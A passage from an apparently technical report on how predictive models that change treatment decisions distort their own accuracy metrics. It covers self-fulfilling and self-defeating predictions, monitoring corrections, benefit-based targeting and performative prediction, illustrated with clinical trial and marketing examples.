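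The effect on the AUC can be large. Suppose a model correctly separates 2,000 patients into two equal groups, in which 40% and 10% will have a harmful event without intervention. If nobody intervenes, 500 patients have an event, 400 of them in the high-risk group, and 1,500 do not, 600 of them in that group. In a randomly chosen pair of one patient with an event and one without, the patient with the event has the higher score 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), and the two tie 44% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

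Now doctors start treating everyone in the high-risk group, and the event rate there falls to 10%. The rate among all patients falls from 25% to 10%, so 300 fewer people have the event. But both groups have the same event rate, so the AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing. If the treatment worked better and cut the high-risk group's rate to 5%, the AUC would be about 0.41, and the model would seem to rank patients in the wrong order.

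The positive predictive value also drops from 40% to 10%. At a threshold probability of 20%, the net benefit falls from 0.125 to −0.063, so on a decision curve drawn from the new data, acting on no one would look better than using the model. If a hospital withdrew the model for this reason, the 300 events would return. The error is in the data, since the 900 treated people counted as false positives include 300 who are well because of the treatment.

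Lenert, Matheny and Walsh gave the problem its usual name in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). They point out that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. They also warn that the standard response to a drop in accuracy, refitting the model to the new data, may not be the best. In the example, a refitted model would predict a 10% risk for everyone, and doctors would no longer have a reason to treat the high-risk group.

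Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treatment prompted by predictions affects measured accuracy, using a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, and supposed that a share of them now received treatment and that it prevented a share of their bad outcomes. As both shares approached 100%, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model and its predictions stayed the same. It fell so far below 0.5 because most of the remaining bad outcomes were among patients with low scores.

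Cooper and colleagues described high accuracy as probably "a necessary, but insufficient, condition" for a decision aid to improve care. That is reasonable for accuracy measured before doctors use the model. As the example shows, accuracy measured after they start using it doesn't have to be high for the model to improve care.

### A harm that looks like a success

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to cause the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give an example about radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital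 is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it helps most.

In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. While everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Average survival is 50%, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, survival drops to 20% in the fast group and stays the same in the slow group. Average survival falls to 40%, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because three-quarters of the survivors now come from the slow group and two-thirds of the deaths from the fast group. Someone who monitored only the AUC would report that the model works better in practice than in testing.

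Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help them. Withholding treatment can be the right choice, but the score's accuracy cannot show whether it is, because patients who go untreated and die make the score look accurate whether or not treatment would have saved them.

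Balcarcel and colleagues use the example of ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients if a model predicts that their chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses her ECMO and she dies. Doctors then cannot discover that a newer version of the machine could have saved patients like her, and a model retrained on the resulting records would predict even lower survival for them.

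### What a change in the AUC can reveal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a rise or fall in the AUC means that patients are worse off. Their main result applies to a simple case with one treatment, one outcome that either happens or doesn't, and one characteristic that divides patients into two groups. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. The relative size of the groups stays the same.

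Under these conditions only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened, and if it falls, the gap has narrowed. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can therefore work out whether that group's outcomes got better or worse. There are eight cases:

| Whom doctors treat under the new policy | Whom they treated before | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
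|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Those likely to do badly lose it | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Those likely to do well gain it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Those at low risk lose it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Those at high risk gain it | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy policy belongs in the first row, where a higher AUC means harm, and the earlier example with 2,000 patients belongs in the last row, where a lower AUC means benefit. Four of the eight cases are harmful, and AUC rises in two of them and falls in the other two.

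When a treatment helps everyone at least a little, the AUC will rise or stay the same if doctors treat the patients with the better outlook, and it will fall if they treat those with the worse outlook. With such a treatment, whether a new policy harms anyone depends on whether it takes treatment away or adds it. The hospital already knew which it would do when it wrote the policy, so the direction of the AUC gives no new information about harm.

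This can happen however accurate the model was to begin with, so an excellent score in testing, even at other hospitals, doesn't rule it out. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the outcomes for many combinations of risk and treatment effect, keeping only treatments that help on average. They found harmful policies that raised the AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, among quite ordinary combinations.

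The table is much less reliable in a real hospital. Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, most models use many patient characteristics, and the AUC also changes when the mix of patients changes or by chance in a small sample. The researchers left treatment policies that already varied between patients to future work. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model may have done harm, when a hospital has deployed it without a proper evaluation.

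### Calibration before and after

Calibration is more informative than the AUC in these examples. The first model predicted a 40% risk for a group in which 10% then had an event. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. If a model was well calibrated under the old policy and nothing else has changed, the difference between its predictions and the new outcomes is the effect of the new policy. Here the new policy reduced events by 30 percentage points in the first case and survival by 20 points in the second. An analyst who recalibrates the model without asking why it was wrong removes this evidence.

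Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Good calibration means that each group's predicted probability equals its actual rate of the outcome. If the same prediction matches the rate under both the old and new treatment policies, the two rates must be equal. So in each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome rate. For the radiotherapy model to stay calibrated, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would have to survive without radiotherapy, the same share as survived with it.

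Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. The hospital in their example wanted to spare patients the side effects of radiotherapy. If it stopped treating a group and survival stayed the same, the model would remain calibrated and the policy would succeed. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and a treatment can have other harms and benefits. It also relies on the simple two-group case. With many characteristics, patients who share a predicted risk of 40% can be quite different, and a policy could help some and harm others without changing their average outcome.

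Even with these limits, the theorem is a problem for hospitals and regulators, which often treat stable accuracy as a sign that a model is safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' documents on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a set of reporting guidelines for prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

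### Monitoring when treatment prevents the predicted event

A hospital can't ignore falling accuracy, because sometimes the model has become worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) lists ordinary reasons for this, including older patients, new treatments and changes in how hospitals measure and record data. The monitoring team has to find out whether the model is failing or the treatment is working, but the AUC can be the same in both cases.

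The problem is worse for a system that acts on its own. When a system only advises, doctors ignore some of its warnings, and the patients they leave untreated provide some evidence of whether the warnings were right. That evidence is missing when a system acts on every warning. If Utah's chatbot refers a woman to a doctor who notices a dangerous combination of drugs, she stays well, and someone reviewing her records may conclude that the referral was unnecessary.

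Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow the model's recommendations, which is an easy first step. Falling accuracy may be a sign of success if doctors almost always follow them. But if they almost never do, the model can't have prevented many events, so the fall needs another explanation.

Tracking patients' outcomes instead of accuracy also takes few resources, but the results are hard to interpret. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may improve because of the season or an unrelated change in care. They may also fail to improve even when the model is accurate, because doctors don't trust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

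The most reliable method is to withhold the model's output from some patients chosen at random and measure its accuracy on them. In the example of 2,000 patients, the hospital might withhold it from 200, half of them from the high-risk group. These 200 would have about 50 events, and the AUC among them would be about 0.70, as it was originally. With the model's help they would have had only 20 events, so withholding it would lead to about 30 avoidable ones. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding the output becomes harder to justify as the model becomes part of normal care. It also lets the hospital compare the event rate with the model (10%) and without it (25%), which is more useful than an AUC. Cluster-randomised trials make the same comparison between whole groups of doctors or hospitals.

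Ansari and colleagues propose a way to avoid withholding anything. They estimate how many events the model has prevented and use that number to correct the accuracy scores. If $P(A)$ is the share of patients who trigger an alert, $P(D\mid A)$ is the share of those patients who have the event, and $CE$ is the change in the overall event rate that the model caused, then

$$\text{corrected positive predictive value} = P(D\mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

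In the example, half the patients trigger an alert, 10% of them have an event, and the model has lowered the overall event rate by 15 percentage points. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.10 + 0.15/0.5 = 0.40, its value before treatment began. Similar formulas restore the sensitivity to 80%, the specificity to 60% and the AUC to 0.70. The negative predictive value needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. That assumption would fail for the pneumonia models, which were meant to keep low-risk patients at home.

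$CE$ is difficult to estimate. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the treatment's effect on the people who received it, multiplied by the share of patients treated, both before and after the model's introduction. The treatment's effect has to be estimated from records in which doctors chose whom to treat, so confounding can distort the estimate. Suppose the treatment reduces risk by 30 points but appears to reduce it by only 20, because doctors gave it to people who were sicker than their records showed. The corrected positive predictive value would then be 30% instead of 40%, and the monitoring team would think that a sound model had deteriorated. The error is smaller when the model leads to few extra treatments. In an intensive care unit that is always full, for example, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do.

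In simulations with a million patients, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value stayed close to the true values, while the uncorrected positive predictive value had a relative error of about 65%. The simulations test the algebra well, but they were easy for the method because the simulated doctors acted only on information the model had, so no hidden confounding distorted the estimates. Real doctors see much that never enters a database. The method also handles only a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, which rules out most systems that take a series of actions.

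Another recent proposal tests whether predictions influence outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, would assign predictions by coin toss before anyone trains a model, and then compare the outcomes of the two groups. The coin toss matters because a real model's high-risk and low-risk patients differ to begin with, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody acted on the predictions. If the event rates after the two predictions have an average of $m$ and differ by $d$, the number of people needed in each group is

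$$N = \frac{2\chi^2\,m(1-m)}{d^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. In the running example, random alerts would lead to event rates of 25% without an alert and 10% with one, if the treatment does nothing for the low-risk group. The formula gives about 50 people per group. This is optimistic, because it is the size at which an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 100 people per group, at a cost of some 15 avoidable events. If the rates were 10% and 9%, the formula would give about 6,600 per group, and a reliable test would need twice as many.

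Gower-Winter and Krempl also looked for the effect in data from a fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect for men's clothing but not for women's, and it was so small that the test detected it in only about half of samples of 100,000. An item's position is not really a prediction, so this example shows more about how hard small effects are to detect than about how the test would work in a hospital. The test can also miss an effect that raises risk for some people and lowers it for others.

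Doctors already know that a sepsis warning is supposed to change what happens, so giving warnings at random to test whether they have any effect would teach doctors too little to justify the harm. The test makes more sense where nobody intends the prediction to affect the outcome. For example, a lender may charge people more because a model predicts that they will default, and the higher payments may then cause them to default.

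### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

These methods are meant to fix the evaluation of a model that ignores treatment. Another approach, called *prediction under intervention*, is to build a model that predicts the outcome under each treatment option open to the doctor and patient. Nan van Geloven, Ruth Keogh and colleagues argue for this approach in their 2024 paper, *The risks of risk assessment*.

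The difference is easiest to see from what an ordinary model estimates. Among patients with characteristics $x$, let $r_1(x)$ be the risk with treatment, $r_0(x)$ the risk without it, and $\pi(x)$ the share whom doctors treated in the past. If doctors' choices among these patients had nothing to do with their prospects, an ordinary model predicts

$$\pi(x)\,r_1(x) + (1-\pi(x))\,r_0(x)$$

The ordinary prediction is an average of the risks with and without treatment, weighted by how often similar patients were treated in the past. For patients whose risk is 40% without treatment and 10% with it, the prediction is 40% at a hospital that treated none of them, 25% at one that treated half and 10% at one that treated them all. Each prediction is accurate at its own hospital, but only the first would warn a doctor that a patient is in danger without treatment. The asthma patients were close to the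 third case.

A model that predicts under intervention gives these patients a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. If doctors begin treating them and 10% have an event, the result matches the prediction for treated patients, so the treatment's success no longer makes the model look inaccurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem about calibration, which concerns models that make the same prediction whatever the treatment.

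Adding a treatment column to an ordinary model is not enough to achieve this. Lenert and colleagues recommend modelling the outcome and the treatment together, but Ansari and colleagues warn that the result is misleading unless the model also includes every common cause of both. Otherwise, confounding can make a useful treatment look harmful, as it did with the frail patients' doctor visits, and the model might predict that a patient would be safer without a drug that would save her life.

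Balcarcel and colleagues list several statistical methods for removing this distortion. One of them, G-computation, fits a model of the outcome from the treatment and all the confounders, then uses it to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. The best data come from large randomised trials with detailed information about each patient. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that they have measured all the important confounders, and they can't check this from the records. Evaluating the model is also harder, because researchers see each patient's outcome under only one of the treatment options. Despite these difficulties, Balcarcel and colleagues rank ordinary prediction models last among the options for guiding treatment, though they accept them for purposes that don't affect care.

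No statistical method can supply outcomes for a treatment that nobody received. If every patient in the records had radiotherapy, for example, the records can't show how long patients survive without it. Cooper and colleagues had this problem in 1997 and planned to use data on pneumonia patients treated at home as well as in hospital to predict outcomes in each setting. But if doctors had continued to send nearly everyone with asthma to intensive care, even those data would have included very few asthma patients treated at home.

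## Are the cases at highest risk the ones that gain most from action?

A model that predicts a patient's risk with and without treatment also estimates the treatment effect. A hospital that can't treat everyone will prevent the most harm by starting with the patients for whom that effect is largest. Organisations more often rank people by their risk without treatment and start with those at highest risk. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, call this risk-based targeting and give examples from humanitarian aid, services for homeless people and early-warning systems in schools. It appeals partly because an analyst can estimate risks from ordinary records, even ones older than the treatment, whereas estimating effects reliably usually takes an experiment. Many people also assume that the worst-off people have the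 most to gain.

### A perfect risk ranking that picks the wrong patients

Suppose a hospital has 100 places on a treatment programme and 200 candidates, half with severe disease and half with mild disease. Treatment cuts the risk of an emergency admission from 50% to 48% for the severe patients and from 20% to 10% for the mild patients. Treating the severe patients would therefore prevent 2 admissions, while treating the mild patients would prevent 10. A model that ranks patients by their risk without treatment will still put all the severe patients first, even if it predicts every risk exactly.

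Choosing a ranking by its AUC leads to this mistake. For predicting admission without treatment, ranking the severe patients first has an AUC of 0.66, while ranking the mild patients first has an AUC of 0.34, which is worse than guessing, even though it prevents five times as many admissions. Net benefit in its diagnostic form also favours the severe group. Labelling the severe patients gives 50 true positives and 50 false positives, and labelling the mild ones gives 20 and 80, so the severe group has the higher net benefit at every threshold, although a true positive is worth far more in the mild group.

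A company that lets an AI agent repair its software can make the same mistake. If its engineers can check 100 repairs a week, they might choose the ones most likely to fail. But some of those may have faults that no engineer would notice by reading the code, so checking simpler repairs could prevent more failures.

### When ranking by risk is good enough

Ranking by risk works if the effect rises with the risk, even if the two aren't strictly proportional. If the treatment cut everyone's risk by a fifth, the severe patients would go from 50% to 40% and the mild ones from 20% to 16%, so the severe patients would gain more. Some medical models assume a proportional effect like this. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) explains that researchers may estimate the risk from untreated patients and then apply the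 same relative reduction, taken from a trial, to everyone. The effect also rose with the risk in the invented clinic at the start, where a doctor's visit lowered a frail patient's risk by 10 points and a robust patient's by 2.5, so sending the frail patients first was right.

Prediction can also be enough when the action doesn't change the predicted outcome. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare taking an umbrella with performing a rain dance. If $\pi$ is the payoff, $X_0$ the action and $Y$ the outcome, the value of doing slightly more of the action is

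$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is what the action is worth in itself, given the outcome. The second is the action's effect on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the second term is zero and a good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance is useful only if it causes rain, so the first term is zero and a forecast doesn't help with the decision. A sepsis warning is much closer to the rain dance, since doctors act on it to change the outcome.

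Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their medical example of an umbrella. The operation relieves pain for years, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little from it. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation for the whole of Medicare, giving that tenth's operations to eligible people of median risk avoided 10,512 futile operations a year. Here the people at highest risk gain least, so the hospital would give priority to people at lower risk.

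The policy would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, almost four for each futile operation avoided. And predicting who will die is enough to decide who gets surgery only if surgery doesn't affect who dies and gives everyone similar relief. The researchers left out deaths in the first month, which the operation may have caused. They also checked that high-risk patients had not had more appointments, physical therapy or injections for their joints, since more care would have suggested that they had more to gain from surgery.

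### Scoring a ranking by benefit

Nobody can check the predicted benefit for a single patient, but a randomised trial lets analysts check the average for a group. They rank the participants by predicted benefit, divide them into, say, four equal groups, and compare treated with untreated people in each. Because treatment was assigned at random, the difference in outcomes estimates the group's average effect. If the ranking is good, the effect will be larger in the groups with higher predicted benefit.

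*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) did this with trials at the City University of New York, in which randomly chosen students received reminders to renew their financial aid applications. In the 2017 trial of 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Students in the lower half of the ranking gained about five percentage points less than those in the upper half. Each student's prediction came from a model that had not been trained on that student's data. Otherwise, a model can place people in the top group because they happened to do well, which makes the group's effect look larger than it is.

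An *uplift curve* extends the comparison to every possible number of places. The horizontal axis is the share of people treated, from the top of the ranking down, and the vertical axis is the total gain. For the 200 patients in the invented hospital, the curves would pass through these points:

| Patients treated | Admissions prevented, ranking by benefit | Choosing at random | Ranking by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
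| 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 150 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 200 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

All the rankings give the same result once everyone is treated, so a ranking matters only when places are scarce or treatment harms some people. A *rank-weighted average treatment effect* summarizes each ranking in one number. The analyst takes the average effect among the top-ranked 1%, 2% and so on, subtracts the average effect in the whole population from each, and averages the differences. With equal weight on every share, ranking by benefit scores about 2.8 percentage points in the example, random choice scores zero, and ranking by risk scores −2.8.

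In the financial aid trial, sending reminders to a random half of the students would have achieved half of the total gain. Athey and colleagues estimated from the uplift curve that sending them to the half least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third. Choosing the half with a *causal forest*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits trial participants into groups with different effects and averages the results, would have achieved 68%. The students least likely to apply probably needed more than a text message, while many of those already close to applying needed only a reminder.

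Statisticians have also adapted the AUC and calibration to assess predictions of benefit. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* calls these measures discrimination for benefit and calibration for benefit. It adds decision accuracy, which measures how well a model identifies patients whose benefit exceeds a chosen threshold. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* extends all three to outcomes such as time to death.

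### Comparisons on customers and patients

Companies often try to keep customers by predicting who is likely to leave and sending those people an offer. Eva Ascarza, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, questioned this practice in *Retention Futility* (2018). In two field experiments, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal message and a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted an offer of extra credit, each to a random sample of customers. Ascarza modelled which customers responded. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”* (2023), targeting the customers most sensitive to the offer instead of those most likely to leave reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting those most likely to leave made more people leave. *Managing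 Churn to Maximize Profits* later reported two field experiments in which ranking customers by the extra profit from an offer, after its cost, was significantly more profitable than competing methods.

The largest difference in medicine comes from *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023). The study combined two trials that had randomly assigned 10,672 people to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140. It used a causal forest to estimate how much the lower target would reduce each person's three-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The average estimated reduction was 9.4 percentage points among people with any predicted benefit, compared with 1.7 points among people with a blood pressure of at least 130, the usual group for treatment.

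The 9.4 points can hardly be right. Over the three years, 9.3% of people with the higher target had an event, compared with 7.7% of those with the lower one, an average effect of 1.6 points. If the lower target cut risk by 9.4 points for the roughly 80% of participants with a predicted benefit, it must have raised risk by about 30 points for the rest, which is not credible. The researchers' calibration check also suggests that real differences in benefit were only about half as large as the forest predicted. Ranking by benefit may still be better than ranking by blood pressure, but this study doesn't establish by how much.

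*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) repeats the 9.4-point figure but adds a more informative example from an Oregon experiment that tested the effects of Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. On average, the insurance had no significant effect on blood pressure, but a later analysis found an improvement in one subgroup, mostly people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. For depression, the people who gained most were older and already had extensive health problems. So even for a single intervention, who should come first can depend on which outcome matters most.

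### Decision curves from trial data

An uplift curve doesn't include the harm of the treatment itself. Vickers, Kattan and Sargent adapted the decision curve for this purpose, using a threshold $T$ that is the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept treatment. If a patient would accept chemotherapy only if it cut her risk of recurrence or death by at least 5 percentage points, then she regards that event as 20 times as bad as the chemotherapy. The score is

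$$\text{net benefit} = \text{reduction in event rate} - T \times \text{share of patients treated}$$

It counts events prevented instead of true positives, so it no longer assumes that treatment helps every ill patient equally.

To calculate it, the analyst applies the model to everyone in a randomised trial and recommends treatment for patients whose predicted reduction exceeds $T$. She then keeps only the patients whose random assignment matched the recommendation. Their event rate estimates what the rate would have been if everyone had followed the model's recommendations.

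Vickers and colleagues tried this on seven trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colorectal cancer, with 3,302 patients. At a threshold of 5 points, following the model meant treating 61% of patients, and 33.2% had a recurrence or died, compared with 32.0% when everyone had chemotherapy and 40.7% when no one did. The model's advantage over treating everyone was equivalent to sparing 16 in every 100 patients chemotherapy without any extra events. At other thresholds it did harm:

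| Smallest reduction in risk that a patient would accept | Treat everyone | Follow the model | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 5 points | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 10 points | −0.014 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 15 points | −0.064 | −0.006 | 0 |

The model helped patients with thresholds between about 4 and 10 points. For someone who would accept chemotherapy for a reduction of 2 points, following the model was equivalent to one extra recurrence or death per 143 patients. Such people are not unusual, since half the breast cancer patients in an earlier survey would have accepted treatment for less than 5 points. These figures probably make the model look somewhat better than it is, because researchers built it from the same trials. When Vickers and colleagues built a separate model from only one of the trials, its advantage at a threshold of 10 points looked twice as large.

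### Why effects are harder to estimate than risks

Suppose the invented hospital runs a trial with 100 severe and 100 mild patients and treats half of each group. The risks can be estimated from the untreated patients, and because the true risks are 30 points apart, the trial will almost always show that the severe group is at higher risk. The effects are only 8 points apart, and each is a difference between two uncertain rates, so the trial will rank the effects in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Choosing whom to treat by the estimated effects would still prevent about 8 admissions on average, compared with 2 when choosing by risk.

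If treatment instead cuts everyone's risk by a tenth, from 50% to 45% and from 20% to 18%, ranking by risk prevents 5 admissions. A trial of the same size would rank the effects wrongly about 40% of the time, so relying on it would prevent fewer than 4 on average. Ranking by a noisy estimate of treatment effect can therefore prevent fewer admissions than ranking by a good estimate of risk, even though the benefit depends on the effect.

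Sharma and Wilder's comparison suggests that this is a common problem. They used five randomised trials, of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most, people at higher risk appeared to gain more, but the estimates were very uncertain. When a model predicted effects from participants' recorded characteristics, targeting by predicted effect was clearly better than targeting by risk only in the class-size trial.

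Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by letting it use outcomes that nobody could know in advance, and targeting by effect did better than targeting by risk in all five trials. But they used the same outcomes to rank people and to score the ranking, which built in much of the advantage. The simulation is more useful for working out how much extra weight someone would have to give the worst off to prefer helping them even if they gain less. In the invented hospital, treating the severe patients first would be justified only if preventing a severe patient's admission mattered more than five times as much as preventing a mild patient's. In the trials, when targeting by effect worked at all, the policymaker usually had to give people at high risk at least 4.5 times the weight of people at low risk for targeting by risk to be the better choice.

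A compromise is to predict risk with a flexible model and use the trial only to learn how the effect depends on risk. Athey and colleagues tried this by assuming that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same amount. If that amount is 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of applying gains about 6.5 percentage points, one with a 5% chance gains about 1.4, and one with a 95% chance gains about 1.1, so reminders should go first to the students in the middle. With half the reminders, this simple model achieved 75% of the total gain, compared with 68% for the causal forest. In simulations, the forest did best only when effects varied much more than they seemed to among the real students, and it did relatively worse when there were half as many students.

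A model that estimates the effect of treatment from risk alone fails when people at the same risk respond differently. Two women can have the same risk of dying from breast cancer but gain different amounts from chemotherapy, because the response depends on whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors. The model would give both women the same priority.

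## What happens when the system changes the population it is tested on?

A hospital that ranks patients by risk or by benefit bases its estimates on patients treated in the past. A few years later, both the patients and their care have changed, partly because of the ranking. Statisticians call a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on a *distribution shift*. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. This tends to work when the shift has an outside cause, such as an aging population, but when the model itself caused the shift, retraining can worsen both its accuracy and the patients' outcomes.

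### Changes that a fixed test set can't show

Changes outside a model can make its predictions much less accurate. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. In 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Better surgery and anaesthesia had probably made surgeons more willing to operate on riskier patients, so predicted mortality rose while actual mortality fell. The AUC showed no systematic decline, even though the gap between predicted and actual mortality grew.

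Regular retraining would have reduced the error. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that the second version of EuroSCORE came 13 years after the first. They add that even a new model is slightly out of date. For example, if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model trained on all five years will be calibrated to the middle of the period.

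Two emergency department studies found that retraining improved models that predict which patients will need a bed. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports an average AUC from 2018 to 2023 of 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports an average calibration error of 5.2 percentage points without retraining and 3.1 with weekly retraining. But both studies replayed old records, so neither model could influence the patients it was tested on.

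A fixed test set doesn't show changes in the population, whether the model or something else caused them. Its patients and outcomes stay as they were when the data were collected, so an unchanged model gets the same score every year. A company that tests its software-repair agent on the same 500 old bugs every month has the same problem. After a year in which the agent wrote most of the code, the product may contain new kinds of bug, some because programmers adopted new tools and others because of how the agent writes code.

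New data reflect both the changes a model causes and those that would have happened anyway, but don't separate them. Between 2003 and 2012, the share of patients in US veterans' hospitals who developed acute kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and several models for predicting the injury increasingly overestimated the risk. Researchers had built those models afterwards from old records, so the models can't have caused the fall. If a hospital had been using one of them at the time, its managers could easily have credited it with the fall.

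### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change their own population. Normally, a developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss (a penalty for inaccurate predictions) on one fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $D(\theta)$ for the population that results when people act on a model with settings $\theta$. The model's average loss in use is then

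$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $Z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the population.

A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the population it has produced, so retraining on that population returns the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model would achieve a lower loss, with each model judged on the population it would itself produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither property implies the other.

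Suppose all the patients on a ward have the same risk of a harmful event, and the hospital publishes one estimate of that risk. Doctors give more preventive care when the estimate is higher, and we assume this makes the event rate 10% minus half the published risk. Before the hospital publishes anything, 10% of patients have an event, so the first model predicts 10%. Publishing this prediction reduces the event rate to 5%, and the hospital retrains the model on the new data.

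| Model | Published risk | Event rate that follows | Brier score in use (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 5% | 0.050 |
| Retrained once | 5% | 7.5% | 0.070 |
| Retrained twice | 7.5% | 6.25% | 0.059 |
| Retrained three times | 6.25% | 6.9% | 0.064 |
| Stable | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.062 |
| Optimal for the Brier score | 17.5% | 1.25% | 0.039 |

Retraining settles at a predicted risk of 6.7%, where the model is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who checked calibration would prefer this model to the first one, which predicted twice as many events as occurred. But 67 of every 1,000 patients have an event under the retrained model, compared with 50 under the first, because the first model's overestimate led doctors to give more preventive care.

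The example doesn't account for the harm or expense of that care. If the treatment is harmful or expensive, preventing the extra 17 events may not justify it. The stable model could then be the better one, but its calibration doesn't show whether it is.

The optimal model predicts 14 times as many events as occur. It has the best Brier score because the exaggeration prompts doctors to prevent nearly all the events, and an outcome that almost never happens is easy to predict. Preventing the events also helps the patients, but the score rewards predictable outcomes whether or not they benefit anyone. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, which can be adapted to students. Suppose 70% of one group would fail an exam and 30% of another, and each point of predicted risk above or below 50% shifts the failure rate by 0.2 points in the same direction.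 The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the resulting failure rates. The optimal model predicts 83% for the weaker group, of whom 77% then fail. It has a lower loss than the stable model because it makes the weaker group more likely to fail, and so makes their results easier to predict.

### When retraining settles down

In the ward example, each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable model, because a one-point change in the published risk moves the event rate by half a point. If doctors reacted more strongly, retraining might never settle. Suppose the event rate were 15% minus 1.2 times the published risk. If the first published risk were 10%, the event rates would be 3%, 11.4%, 1.3% and then 13.4%, and the swings would keep growing.

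Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to converge on a single stable model:

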